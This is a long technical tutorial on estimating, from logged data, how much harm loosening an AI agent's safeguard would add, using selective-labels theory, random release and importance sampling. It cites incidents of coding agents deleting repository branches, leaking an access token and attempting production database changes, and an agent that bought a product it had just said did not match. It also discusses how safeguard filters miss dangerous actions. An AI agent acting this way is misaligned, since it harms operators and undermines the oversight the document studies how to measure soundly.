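# Estimating the safety impact of loosening an AI safeguard from logged behavior

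## The question, the log and a running example

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands or sending requests over a network. After each action, it uses the result to choose the next one. Each request to an outside program is a tool call, and one run of the agent on a task is a session, which may include many tool calls. Organizations that run agents usually add a safeguard that stops some of the actions an agent proposes. Safeguards also interfere with harmless work, so an operator will sometimes want to loosen one, letting through some of the actions it used to stop. The problem is to forecast how much harm the change will add, using records from when the safeguard was still in force.

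### Safeguards and the case for loosening them

Safeguards take several forms. A filter gives each proposed action a risk score and blocks the action if the score is too high. A permission prompt pauses the agent until a person says yes or no. An action limit rules out a class of actions in advance, such as payments above a certain amount or the use of tools that can delete data. Operators tend to combine these. For example, OpenAI runs its coding agent Codex inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that restricts where the agent can write files and whether it can reach the network. Command rules allow routine commands outside the sandbox and can block dangerous ones, while higher-risk actions stop for review (OpenAI, 2026). The harms are often mundane. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases in which a coding agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after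 misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to a production database.

The usual complaint about a safeguard is false alarms, and fewer false alarms tend to mean more misses. The first stage of Anthropic's filter blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second stage, which re-examines whatever the first has flagged, brought false alarms down to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose to 17%. (The dangerous set held only 52 actions, so the miss rates are rough.)

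Safeguards can also cause delays. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, of which 720 reached outside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of those 720. People who face that many prompts stop reading them closely, which is called approval fatigue. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of their prompts. Hospitals have a similar problem with automatic alerts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a sepsis warning system that raised alerts for 18% of hospitalized patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

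Loosening a safeguard may also protect users better if it keeps them from disabling it. Some frustrated users switch the restrictions off altogether or write exceptions so broad that few restrictions remain. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with the word "python". But we cannot tell from this how much harm the looser version would add.

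### A running example

The running example is invented and uses round numbers. A company runs a coding agent that proposes 1,000,000 tool calls a month. A filter scores each call for risk from 0 to 100 and blocks every call that scores 50 or above. The company is considering raising this threshold to 70, which would allow calls that score at least 50 but less than 70. These calls form the released band, which holds 20,000 calls a month, or 2% of all proposals. The company will accept at most 200 extra harms a month.

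| Risk score | Current filter | Proposed filter | Outcome of running the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | Runs | Runs | In the log |
| 50 to below 70 (20,000 calls) | Blocks | Runs | Unknown |
| 70 and above | Blocks | Blocks | Unknown, but irrelevant to the change |

Reviewers need a definition of harm that they can apply the same way before and after the change. Suppose the company counts an event such as lost data, a leaked credential or a broken production service as harm if it can be traced to the proposed call, or to what the agent did instead after a block. Each proposed call then scores 1 if harm followed and 0 otherwise. This gives a leaked password and a deleted database the same score, so a company that cares about the difference would need separate counts or weights for severity.

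The company could also try the new threshold on part of its traffic and count the harmful outcomes. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) reports that such controlled experiments on a search engine require a complete implementation of the change and typically take a couple of months. With a safeguard, a trial of the full change also exposes real systems to the harm the company is trying to estimate. These drawbacks are why it is useful to learn as much as possible from the existing log.

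### What the log leaves out

Agent logs can be detailed. Codex can export user prompts, approval decisions, tool results, and a record of each network connection that the sandbox allowed or denied. But a blocked call produces a decision and no result. In the telemetry Anthropic documents for Claude Code, a decision entry shows whether the call went ahead, what kind of source made the decision and, with detailed logging on, the command the agent proposed. It omits the fields that exist only after execution. For its desktop agent Cowork, Anthropic likewise documents a result entry that appears only when a tool completes.

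Such a log may not even show how large the released band is. Claude Code's decision entry records the classifier's verdict but no score, and a check that fails partway through can appear as a block. An operator who plans to move a threshold should therefore store the scores and record these failures separately from genuine detections.

Statisticians call the missing outcomes the selective labels problem, a name that comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues. Their example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge has released that defendant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains the problem through small loans. A lender can test a stricter rule by looking up how the borrowers it would have refused actually repaid, but can't test a looser rule this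 way because the additional applicants never got a loan. Likewise, the coding agent's log would show what the newly blocked calls had done if the company lowered its threshold from 50 to 30, but not what the newly allowed calls would do if it raised the threshold from 50 to 70, because those calls never ran. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) makes the general point about tool-using agents, noting that logged sessions show only the executed call and lack the values of the alternatives.

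*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes $Y^*$ for the outcome a case would have if it went ahead, and $Z$ for an indicator that equals 1 if it did go ahead and 0 otherwise. The recorded outcome is then $Y = ZY^*$. Every blocked call is therefore recorded as zero, whatever it would have done, and an analyst who averages over the whole log will treat the released band as harmless.

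Without further assumptions, the log gives only a very wide range for the extra harm. If blocks themselves never lead to harm, the range in the example runs from 0 (no released call does damage) to 20,000 a month (all of them do). D'Amour calls the cases that the old rule refused and the new one would accept the "ambiguous set", and shows that the width of the range is proportional to that set's share of all cases. The company's limit of 200 is near the bottom of the range, so the range doesn't show whether the new rule would stay within the limit.

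### Policies, propensities and coverage

The context $x$ of a decision consists of the session so far, the proposed call and its risk score. The action $a$ on the call is either "run" or "block", and $Y$ is 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise.

The logging policy, $\mu(a \mid x)$, is the agent and safeguard as they ran when the log was recorded, treated as one rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each context. The target policy, $\pi(a \mid x)$, is the same agent with the loosened safeguard. Both policies also include the agent's choice of which call to propose. If the agent proposes the same calls under either safeguard, the policies differ only in whether they run or block a call, so we can look at that decision alone.

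The propensity of a logged case is the probability that the logging policy had of taking the action it took in that case. If a filter lets through a random tenth of a certain kind of call, each call of that kind it let through has a propensity of 0.1.

The harm rate of the target policy is

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\; \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid x, a\,].$$

$V(\pi)$ is the average harm that follows when contexts are drawn from the agent's ordinary work and the target policy, $\pi$, decides what to do in each. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) defines the value of a policy in this way for rewards such as clicks on a web page. Off-policy evaluation means estimating $V(\pi)$ from data that a different policy, $\mu$, produced.

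To get an estimate that is right on average, Dudík and colleagues make a standard assumption that amounts to coverage, namely that $\mu(a \mid x) > 0$ wherever $\pi(a \mid x) > 0$. In other words, the old policy must have had some chance of taking any action that the new policy might take. The running example violates this assumption for the calls that the change would affect. The target policy runs a call that scores 55 with probability 1, but the logging policy ran it with probability 0. A longer log does not help, because a full year would contain 240,000 blocked calls in the band and no outcomes of running them. The most direct repair is random release, in which the operator lets a known, randomly chosen share of normally blocked actions go ahead.

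Besides coverage, the estimate requires an assumption that Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, calls no unmeasured confounding. This means that whoever or whatever chose the action did not use information that is relevant to the outcome but missing from the recorded context. Bottou and colleagues show what can go wrong with an example of two kidney stone treatments, each given to 350 patients. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Yet surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had chosen the less invasive procedure more often for small stones, which are easier to treat, and this made it look better overall.

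Different safeguards can fail different conditions. A filter with a fixed threshold decides on the score alone, so a log that includes the scores contains the full reason for each block, but coverage is zero above the threshold. Permission prompts may well offer coverage, because users approve some risky-looking commands and refuse others, but users may also know things that the log does not contain. If they approve a deletion mainly when they know that the files are disposable, the approved deletions will make deletions in general look safer than they are.

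### Where the methods come from

The basic technique comes from survey sampling. In 1952 Horvitz and Thompson described how to correct for unequal chances of selection by weighting each person by one divided by their chance of being selected, so that someone with a 1-in-10 chance counts for ten. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards, adopted related ideas; Dudík and colleagues point to work by Precup, Sutton and Singh in 2000. Web companies later had large logs and a commercial reason to use them. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) treated testing a news recommender on data from another "logging policy" as off-policy evaluation, and Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) tested the approach on logs from Yahoo!'s front page in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News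 Article Recommendation Algorithms*. Bottou and colleagues asked how Bing's advertising system would have performed with a different scoring model, assuming that users and advertisers would not react to the change.

Off-policy evaluation has only recently been applied to language-model agents. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) includes a logged shopping session in which the agent stated that a product did not match the request, then clicked to buy it. An analyst therefore cannot safely infer a missing outcome from the agent's stated plans.

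### The increase in harm, and what happens after a block

The company's limit concerns extra harms, and the increase is much easier to estimate than the total. Calls below 50 run under both policies and calls at 70 or above run under neither, so their harms cancel out of the comparison if the agent's proposals stay the same. Suppose calls below 50 caused around 5,000 harms a month, independently of one another. Chance alone could easily move that number by 140 in either direction, which is most of the 200 extra harms the company is trying to detect. Harms that reviewers miss among those calls would distort an estimate of the total, but they cancel out of the increase.

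What remains is the released band:

$$\text{extra harms per month} = 20{,}000 \times (r_{\text{run}} - r_{\text{block}}),$$

where $r_{\text{run}}$ is the average probability of harm if a call in the band runs, and $r_{\text{block}}$ is the average probability of harm if the filter blocks it. The limit of 200 means that the difference may be at most one percentage point.

We can't assume that $r_{\text{block}}$ is zero for an agent, because an agent carries on after a block. Zero works in the lending example because an applicant who gets no loan cannot default on it. Of the 720 boundary-crossing actions in the Codex snapshot, the reviewing system denied 7. In 4 of those cases the agent continued by a safer route, and in 3 it stopped and asked the user. Other routes can be worse. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports on 300 runs in which three reviewers compared a coding agent that had a guard intervening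 during execution with the same agent without the guard. The guard prevented abnormal behavior in 129 runs, but in 7 it introduced abnormal behavior that the unguarded agent had not shown, and in 55 some harmless work went unfinished.

The size of $r_{\text{block}}$ can decide whether the company should accept the change. Suppose 1.2% of released calls would do harm. If blocks lead to no harm, the change adds 240 harms a month and the company should reject it. If the agent's detours after a block already cause harm 0.4% of the time, the change adds 160 and is acceptable. The log contains evidence on $r_{\text{block}}$ but none on $r_{\text{run}}$, because the current filter blocks every call in the band. Reviewers can follow the blocked sessions to see what the agent did next.

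## Finding out what happens when blocked actions go ahead

Before estimating anything, the company should check which parts of the planned change its log covers. The log will be missing outcomes for the released band, the actions that are blocked now but would be allowed under the looser safeguard. For this and any other gap, the company has to get the missing outcomes some other way or accept a range instead of a single estimate.

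### Checking coverage

The check begins with writing the current safeguard as a policy, which means stating the probability that it runs a proposed call in each context. The company's filter looks only at the risk score, $s$:

$$\mu(\text{run} \mid x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s < 50 \\ 0 & \text{if } s \ge 50 \end{cases}$$

A spending cap works the same way. If an agent may pay up to 100 dollars, the probability is 1 for payments up to that amount and 0 above it. With human approval, $\mu(\text{run} \mid x)$ is the chance that the person approves a call of this kind, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Nobody sets this number, so the operator has to estimate it from past approvals.

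The operator then writes the target policy in the same form and looks for calls that it might run but the logging policy never would. For the move from 50 to 70, these are all the calls in the band. Off-policy methods reweight logged cases to resemble what the target policy would have done. They can't do this in the band, because every logged call there was blocked and the target policy never blocks there, so every case gets a weight of zero.

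Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out how large the resulting error is. With harm as the outcome, the estimated harm rate is too low, on average, by

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a:\,\mu(a \mid x)=0} \pi(a \mid x)\,\Pr(Y=1 \mid x,a)\Big].$$

For the company, this is $0.02 \times r_{\text{run}}$ per proposed call. If 1% of the released calls would do harm, the estimate leaves out 200 harms a month, which is all the harm that running the band would cause.

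Human approval can fail the check too. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some defendants may not be eligible for bail, so the records contain no outcomes for people like them. Users of a coding agent may likewise refuse every command that would wipe a disk, even if they approve 60% of deletions overall. The operator should therefore break approvals down by type of command and look for types that nobody approves.

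### What to record

Stripe, a payments company, has faced the same problem with card fraud. Its software scores each payment for risk and blocks those with high scores, so Stripe never learns whether a blocked payment was really fraudulent. Manapat's 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, describes how the company dealt with this. For each payment, Stripe logged an identifier, the risk score, the probability of letting the payment through, the decision the filter would have made by itself, and the decision Stripe actually carried out.

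An operator of agents needs those fields and two more. One is the version of the rule. If the company had moved its threshold from 45 to 50 halfway through a month, the probability of running a call that scored 47 would have jumped from 0 to 1 that day, and an analyst who didn't know the date would use the wrong probability for such calls in half the month. Retraining the scoring model causes a similar problem, because a score of 55 may not mean the same thing afterward.

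The other field is the later outcome, which may not be known for some time. Cardholders may need weeks or months to notice and dispute a fraudulent payment, so according to Manapat, Stripe left out the most recent 60 days of data when it trained and tested a new model. A leaked credential can also go unused for weeks. The company should choose a waiting period in advance and use the same one for released and blocked calls.

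### Random release

Manapat's talk uses the same thresholds as the running example. Stripe blocks payments that score above 50. When a business complains about false alarms, someone proposes raising the threshold to 70. Nobody can say what would happen, because Stripe has no outcomes for payments that score above 50.

Stripe first let each payment that it would have blocked go through with a probability of 5%. In Manapat's made-up example, 900,000 out of 1,000,000 payments score below 50, and 10,000 of those turn out to be fraud. The other 100,000 score above 50 and would normally be blocked. Stripe lets 5,000 of them through, and 4,000 of those are fraud. Each released payment represents 20 that scored above 50, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraud. The filter's precision, the share of blocked payments that are fraud, is 4,000 out of 5,000, or 0.80. Its recall, the share of all fraud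 that it blocks, is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 0.89.

A flat 5% has a drawback, which is that Stripe pays for a lot of obvious fraud. A payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so releasing it costs money and teaches little, while a payment that scores 51 could easily be legitimate. Stripe therefore switched to a probability that falls as the score rises. Manapat compares this to a risk team that allows 10,000 dollars of deliberate fraud a month and wants to spend most of it near the threshold. With different probabilities, each payment that goes through gets a weight of one divided by its own probability:

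| Risk score | Probability of going through | Went through? | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Yes | Legitimate | 1 |
| 45 | 1 | Yes | Fraud | 1 |
| 55 | 0.3 | No | Unknown | – |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | Yes | Legitimate | 4 |
| 65 | 0.2 | Yes | Fraud | 5 |

Stripe can now test any threshold by adding up weights instead of counting payments. The fraud in the table weighs 6 in total. A filter that blocks above 50 stops payments weighing 9, of which 5 is fraud. The same rows give results for a stricter filter and a looser one:

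| Block above | Weight blocked | Fraud in it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 62 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Four payments are far too few for a real estimate, but the method is the same with millions. The estimates become erratic if some of the release probabilities are tiny. Stripe tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, and both jumped around. Manapat traced the jumps to single payments with very high scores. If Stripe releases one in 10,000 of these, each released payment has a weight of 10,000, so the estimates jump when it enters the window and again when it leaves.

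The coding-agent company can avoid that problem because it doesn't need to release anything that scores 70 or above. Suppose it lets each call in the band run with 5% probability. Over a month, 1,000 calls run and 8 of them cause harm. That is a rate of 0.8%, or 160 harms a month if the whole band ran. To get the increase in harm, the company subtracts the harm that follows blocks, which it can measure in the 19,000 calls that stayed blocked. Chance alone determined which calls ran, so the two groups should be alike on average, even in ways the log doesn't record.

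The estimate of 160 is under the limit of 200, but it is based on only 8 harms. With 11 harms it would have been 220, and a difference of three could easily be due to chance. The month's data still narrowed the range a great deal, since the log alone was consistent with anything from 0 to 20,000.

Staff must not overrule the random draw. If an engineer quietly holds back the calls that look worst, the true probabilities of release no longer match the recorded ones, which can bias the estimate. The company also has to decide what counts as one case, because agents retry blocked calls. Manapat notes that a fraudster may likewise try the same card ten times in a row, and recommends releasing or blocking the whole payment session together.

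### How much to release, and where

A random release causes some of the harm that the safeguard exists to prevent, so the operator will want to learn as much as possible from each one. Several groups have studied how to do this, mostly for websites, where the outcome is a reward such as a click. Some of their results change when the outcome is harm.

The operator's tolerance for risk limits the share of blocked actions it can release. In *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*, Wan, Kveton and Song (2022) require the policy that collects the data to earn at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of what the current policy earns, whatever the true rewards are. They show that this holds only if the new policy takes every action at least $1-\epsilon$ times as often as the current one. The company's filter blocks the band with probability 1, so it must keep blocking with probability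 at least $1-\epsilon$. With a tolerance of 5%, it can release at most 5%. Earlier data can raise this limit by ruling out the worst possibilities, so a first month without serious trouble may justify releasing a larger share in the second.

Actions that both policies take equally often cancel out of the comparison, so Wan and colleagues advise against collecting any data on them. For the company, this means releasing only blocked actions with scores from 50 to below 70.

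A common way to collect data safely is to follow the current policy 95% of the time and act at random otherwise. Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, prove that this is often suboptimal. In their example, the current policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and data collection must earn at least 80% of that policy's reward. Under this constraint, mixing in random choices raises the probability of the rarest action from 10% to at most 20.5%, while the best design raises it to 26%. The simple mixture is optimal when the current policy uses only two different probabilities, as with a filter that blocks a call with probability 1 and runs it with probability 0.

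Releasing too little has a cost as well. Douglas and colleagues derive a condition under which sampling an action is sure to give a smaller average squared error than leaving it out. If we treat the band as a single kind of case with $n$ calls and a harm rate of $h$, the release probability $p$ should satisfy

$$p > \frac{1}{h\,(n+1)}.$$

With 20,000 calls and a harm rate of 0.8%, the threshold is about 0.6%, or 125 calls, among which the company would expect one harm. So a useful rule of thumb is to release enough calls to expect at least one harm. Below that level the estimate may be so noisy that assuming zero would do about as well. (Assuming zero would of course be a terrible way to judge a safeguard.)

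Douglas and colleagues' main result gives the best logging probabilities when the operator already has a good idea of the rewards. The logging policy should take each action in proportion to $\pi(a \mid x)\sqrt{m(x,a)}$, where $m(x,a)$ is the chance of a reward. On a music service, the logging policy that gives the most precise estimate therefore also plays people more of what they like. If the outcome is harm instead of reward, that policy takes dangerous actions more often than the target policy would. In one of their examples, one action produces the outcome 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. The target policy takes the first action in 10% of cases, while the most precise logging policy takes it in 25%, two and a half times as often.

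The company's real constraint is the number of harms it causes along the way, and this leads to a different answer. Suppose it divides the band into groups by score, where group $i$ has $n_i$ calls, a harm rate of $h_i$ and a release probability of $p_i$. If the company draws each release independently, then

$$\text{expected harms from the releases} = \sum_i n_i h_i p_i,$$

$$\text{variance of the estimated total} = \sum_i n_i h_i \left(\frac{1}{p_i} - 1\right).$$

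Each group's weight in both sums is proportional to $n_i h_i$, the harm it would do if all of it ran. So for a given number of expected harms, the variance is smallest when the company releases every group at the same rate. At a 5% rate, if the whole band would cause 160 harms, the releases cause 8 harms on average and the typical error of the estimate is about 55.

A release rate that falls as the score rises, like Stripe's, makes sense when high scores also go with larger harms. If the average harm in one group is four times as large as in another, the best release rate for the first group is half the rate for the second.

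Two other studies let data collection run over many steps, as agents do when they work. In *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024) look for the most precise way to collect data without causing more harm than running the target policy would. In a simulated grid world, an earlier method that ignored safety caused about 1.6 times as much harm as running the target policy, while theirs caused about 15% less. Their method also reached a given accuracy with less than half the total harm. For a safeguard, however, the target policy is the loosened version, so a guarantee of causing no more harm than the target policy gives little reassurance to a company that doesn't yet know whether the loosened version is safe.

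In *SaVeR*, Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024) instead compare the harm with that of a known default policy, which is closer to the company's situation. Their method tracks a safety budget and returns to the default policy whenever the budget runs out. They also prove that in some environments no method can collect the data both safely and efficiently, even with advance knowledge of how variable the outcomes are.

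The company could copy the budget by ending its releases after, say, 15 harms. It should write this rule down beforehand and account for it in the analysis. Stopping after a run of bad luck tends to make the observed harm rate too high, because the company never collects data from the quieter weeks that might have followed.

### Why approvals are not random releases

An operator that uses permission prompts has data on some of the calls that a looser safeguard would let through, since users approve some of them. Estimates based on these approved calls can have large errors, because approvals also reflect things that users know and the log doesn't show.

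Suppose users see 1,000 prompts, each asking them to approve a file deletion. In 500 cases the user knows that the files are disposable and approves 90% of the time, and none of these deletions would do harm. In the other 500 the user is unsure and approves 10% of the time, and a tenth of these deletions would destroy something valuable. The log contains 500 approved deletions, of which 5 did harm, a rate of 1%. If the operator removed the prompt and let all 1,000 deletions run, 50 would do harm, a rate of 5%.

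Reweighting does not help, because the log doesn't distinguish the two kinds of deletion. An analyst would see that users approved half of all deletions, give each approved one a weight of 2, and estimate 10 harms instead of 50. This is confounding, as with the two kidney stone treatments, except that the log doesn't record what the user knew, whereas the medical records included the size of the stones.

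Approvers' private knowledge can distort the log even if it doesn't improve their decisions. There is some evidence that it often doesn't. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports that 90% of judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Overrides would be as good as random releases only if they were unrelated to the outcome. A user who consistently approves dangerous deletions and refuses harmless ones distorts the log as much as a user who is consistently right, but in the other direction.

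Asking users for the missing information can make approvals more useful. If the approval prompt had a box for "these files are disposable", the log would separate deletions of disposable files from other deletions, and the approved deletions in each group would give a fair picture of that group. But users may still know something relevant that the operator didn't think to ask about.

### Comparing strict and lenient approvers

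Approvers also differ in how readily they say yes, and researchers have used these differences to fill gaps in records of bail decisions. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. A lenient judge releases people a strict judge would have detained, and the records show what those people did.

Lakkaraju and colleagues turned this into a method called contraction. *A Causal Approach for Selective Labels*, an unpublished draft by Mathioudakis, discusses its limits. For example, a company's central desk randomly assigns 1,000 of an agent's approval prompts to each of two approvers. The lenient approver allows 900 calls, 27 of which do harm. The strict approver allows 800, 20 of which do harm. The company wants to know how an automatic filter would perform if it also allowed 800 in 1,000.

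1. Start with the 900 calls that the lenient approver let through, since their outcomes are in the log.
2. Have the filter score these calls and remove the 100 that it rates as riskiest.
3. Count the harms among the 800 that remain. Suppose there are 15.

The filter would then cause 15 harms per 1,000 prompts, compared with 20 for the strict approver at the same approval rate. Kleinberg and colleagues used this kind of comparison in 2018 and found that algorithms could do better than some judges at reducing repeat offenses. The calculation assumes that the filter would also refuse the 100 calls that the lenient approver refused. Outcomes are missing for any of those calls that the filter would have allowed.

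Contraction can only remove cases from what someone has already allowed, which limits its use for loosening a safeguard. Mathioudakis says its major drawback is that it needs judges at the right level of leniency. In the example, it can assess a filter that approves 800 or 850 calls in 1,000 but not one that approves 950, because no approver has approved that many. A fixed threshold provides no variation in leniency. The company in the running example could use the method only if it had at some point randomly assigned projects to thresholds of 50 and 70, in which case it could compare the two groups directly.

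In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2023) treat the choice of approver as an instrumental variable. Such comparisons are valid only if three conditions hold. Approvers must differ in what they approve. Among calls with the same recorded features, which approver gets a call must be unrelated to how dangerous it is. And the choice of approver may affect what the log shows about a call only by changing whether the call runs. A desk that assigns prompts at random satisfies the second condition. Ordinary permission prompts usually don't, since they go to whoever is running the agent, and people who approve everything may also have riskier or safer projects than others.

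Even when all three conditions hold, they do not determine the harm rate. The lenient approver let through 100 more calls than the strict one and saw 7 more harms, which suggests a rate of 7% among the extra calls. Chen and colleagues show that this ratio equals the harm rate of all calls with the same recorded features only if the amount by which approvers differ over a call is uncorrelated with how dangerous the call is. They rightly consider this assumption too strong, since approvers tend to agree about calls that are plainly safe or plainly dangerous and to split over the doubtful ones.

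Without that assumption, the records give a range. Suppose the company wants to know how many harms would follow if it approved all 1,000 prompts. Based on the lenient approver's record, the number is between 27, if none of the 100 refused calls would have done harm, and 127, if all of them would. The strict approver's record gives 20 to 220. Both approvers saw the same mix of calls, so apart from sampling error the answer must lie in both ranges, which leaves 27 to 127. Here both ends of the range come from the lenient approver's record, but they can also come from different approvers. D'Amour explains that combining approvers in this way can give a narrower range than relying on only the most lenient one, which is what Lakkaraju and colleagues had proposed.

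### Working with a range when nothing was released

If the company can neither release calls nor find a lenient approver, it is back to the range of 0 to 20,000 extra harms. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that all methods of guessing the missing outcomes depend on assumptions that nobody can verify. For example, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* assumes that experts are right when they consistently refuse a kind of case, and fills in a bad outcome. This may be reasonable for commands that wipe a disk, but with a filter that blocks the whole band, it would count every released call as a harm and return the top of the range.

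A more useful approach is to state an assumption openly and see how far it can bend before the decision changes, which is called sensitivity analysis. The company has outcomes for calls just below the threshold. Suppose that 0.6% of calls scoring from 45 to below 50 cause harm and that blocks cause none. If the released band is $k$ times as risky, the change adds

$$20{,}000 \times 0.006 \times k = 120k$$

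harms a month. The company would stay within its limit of 200 as long as $k$ is at most about 1.67. It can then ask its engineers whether calls in the band could plausibly be 67% riskier than those just below it.

For this filter they probably could be, because the score is supposed to rise with risk and the band extends to 70. The band may also contain kinds of calls that rarely score below 50, such as changes to access rights, and the neighboring calls provide no evidence about these. An estimate like this could justify moving the threshold from 50 to 52. It is weak evidence for a move to 70, though the company can use it to work out what results it would need from a random release.

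### When random release is too dangerous

Stripe could accept some fraud because a fraudulent payment loses a limited amount of money, which someone can pay back. Many harms from agents are also limited and repairable. A broken test server or a deleted working copy, for example, might take an afternoon to fix. But an agent can also cause irreversible harm by publishing private data or destroying the only copy of a database.

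The safety constraints in this research apply to the average outcome, so they do not guard against such events. Wan and colleagues, for instance, require the expected reward during data collection to be almost as high as under the current policy. An operator can meet that condition while releasing 5% of blocked calls and still let through one that deletes a customer's records. The harm may also fall on people who never agreed to take part. Where a single bad outcome would be irreversible or severe, the operator should not release even a small share of calls at random.

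The company can often separate such calls from the rest. Suppose that 2,000 of the 20,000 calls in the band could delete data without a backup or send it outside the company. The company could leave these out of the draw and release 5% of the other 18,000, but the results would then apply only to those 18,000. Based on the log alone, the 2,000 excluded calls could still cause anywhere from 0 to 2,000 extra harms, and the top of that range is ten times the limit. So the new rule should keep blocking them unless the company can find out by other means what they do.

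The company may be able to make some blocked actions safe enough to release. For example, if it takes a snapshot of a database before each released call, it can undo a bad deletion with an hour of restoring instead of losing the data. But the harm measured in such a trial is a fair forecast of harm after the safeguard is loosened only if the company keeps taking snapshots.

The company can use a sandbox, with a copy of the files and fake credentials, to run calls that nobody should run on real systems. A deletion that would remove the wrong folder will usually remove it in the copy too. Other harms are harder to reproduce because the sandbox has no customers and its closed network hides what would have happened to data that left it. A call may also look harmless because it fails in the sandbox for lack of some service. To check how many harms the sandbox misses, the company can rerun a sample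 of calls that scored below 50, which already run on real systems, and include some that are known to have done harm. If the sandbox reproduces only half of the real harms, and misses harms in the released band at the same rate, the band will look about half as dangerous as it is.

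## Reweighting the log with importance sampling

With a 5% random release, the company has outcomes for about 1,000 of the 20,000 calls in the released band. It can use importance sampling to weight these outcomes and forecast the harm from running all 20,000 calls. Each outcome's weight is the probability of the logged action under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. If the target policy would take an action 20 times as often as the logging policy did, each logged case of that action counts 20 times. A few heavily weighted harms can therefore dominate the estimate.

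### Deriving the estimator

The importance weight of record $i$ is the target policy's probability of the logged action divided by its propensity:

$$w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}.$$

Four lines lead from the harm rate of the target policy to something the company can compute:

$$\begin{aligned}
V(\pi) &= \mathbb{E}_x \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, a] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_x \sum_a \mu(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, a] \\
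&= \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\,w\,Y\,] \\
&\approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i Y_i .
\end{aligned}$$

1. The first line is the definition of the harm rate. It describes next month only if the agent goes on meeting the same kinds of cases as in the log.
2. The second line multiplies and divides by $\mu(a \mid x)$. This requires coverage, because we can't divide by zero.
3. The third line uses the outcomes that followed when the logging policy took an action in place of the outcomes that would follow if the target policy took it. This requires that there is no unmeasured confounding. It also requires what Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, calls consistency, which means that the recorded outcome is the one the action would have under the target policy too. Database snapshots that stop when the trial ends would break this assumption.
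4. The fourth line replaces an average over all possible cases with an average over $n$ logged ones. The result is right on average if the recorded propensities are correct, but in any one month it can be far off.

In the released band, each call that ran has a weight of $1/0.05 = 20$, and each call that stayed blocked has a weight of 0. The 8 harms therefore give a forecast of $8 \times 20 = 160$ a month, the same as before.

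The company also weights harms that follow blocks. Since a call in the band stayed blocked with probability 0.95, it subtracts $1/0.95$, or about 1.05, for each of these harms. If 76 of the 19,000 blocked calls led to harm, the company would subtract 80, leaving a forecast of 80 extra harms. These small weights add almost nothing to the uncertainty. To keep the numbers simple, we assume from here on that blocks lead to no harm.

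If the company draws each release independently, a harm with weight $w$ adds $w(w-1)$ to the estimated squared standard error. Eight harms with a weight of 20 give $8 \times 20 \times 19 = 3{,}040$, so the standard error is about 55, which is more than the gap of 40 between the estimate and the limit. If the company releases whole sessions together and the 8 harms came in pairs from 4 sessions, the standard error rises to 78, because the log then contains only four independent observations of harm. Turning either standard error into a proper confidence bound takes more care.

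### How one harm can move the estimate by 100

Suppose the company copies Stripe and lowers the release probability as the score rises, from 20% at the bottom of the band to 1% at the top. The calls in the band would still cause 160 harms if they all ran.

| Risk score | Calls | Release probability | Weight | Harms if all ran | Contribution to squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to below 55 | 8,000 | 20% | 5 | 48 | 192 |
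| 55 to below 60 | 6,000 | 10% | 10 | 42 | 378 |
| 60 to below 65 | 4,000 | 4% | 25 | 40 | 960 |
| 65 to below 70 | 2,000 | 1% | 100 | 30 | 2,970 |
| Total | 20,000 | | | 160 | 4,500 |

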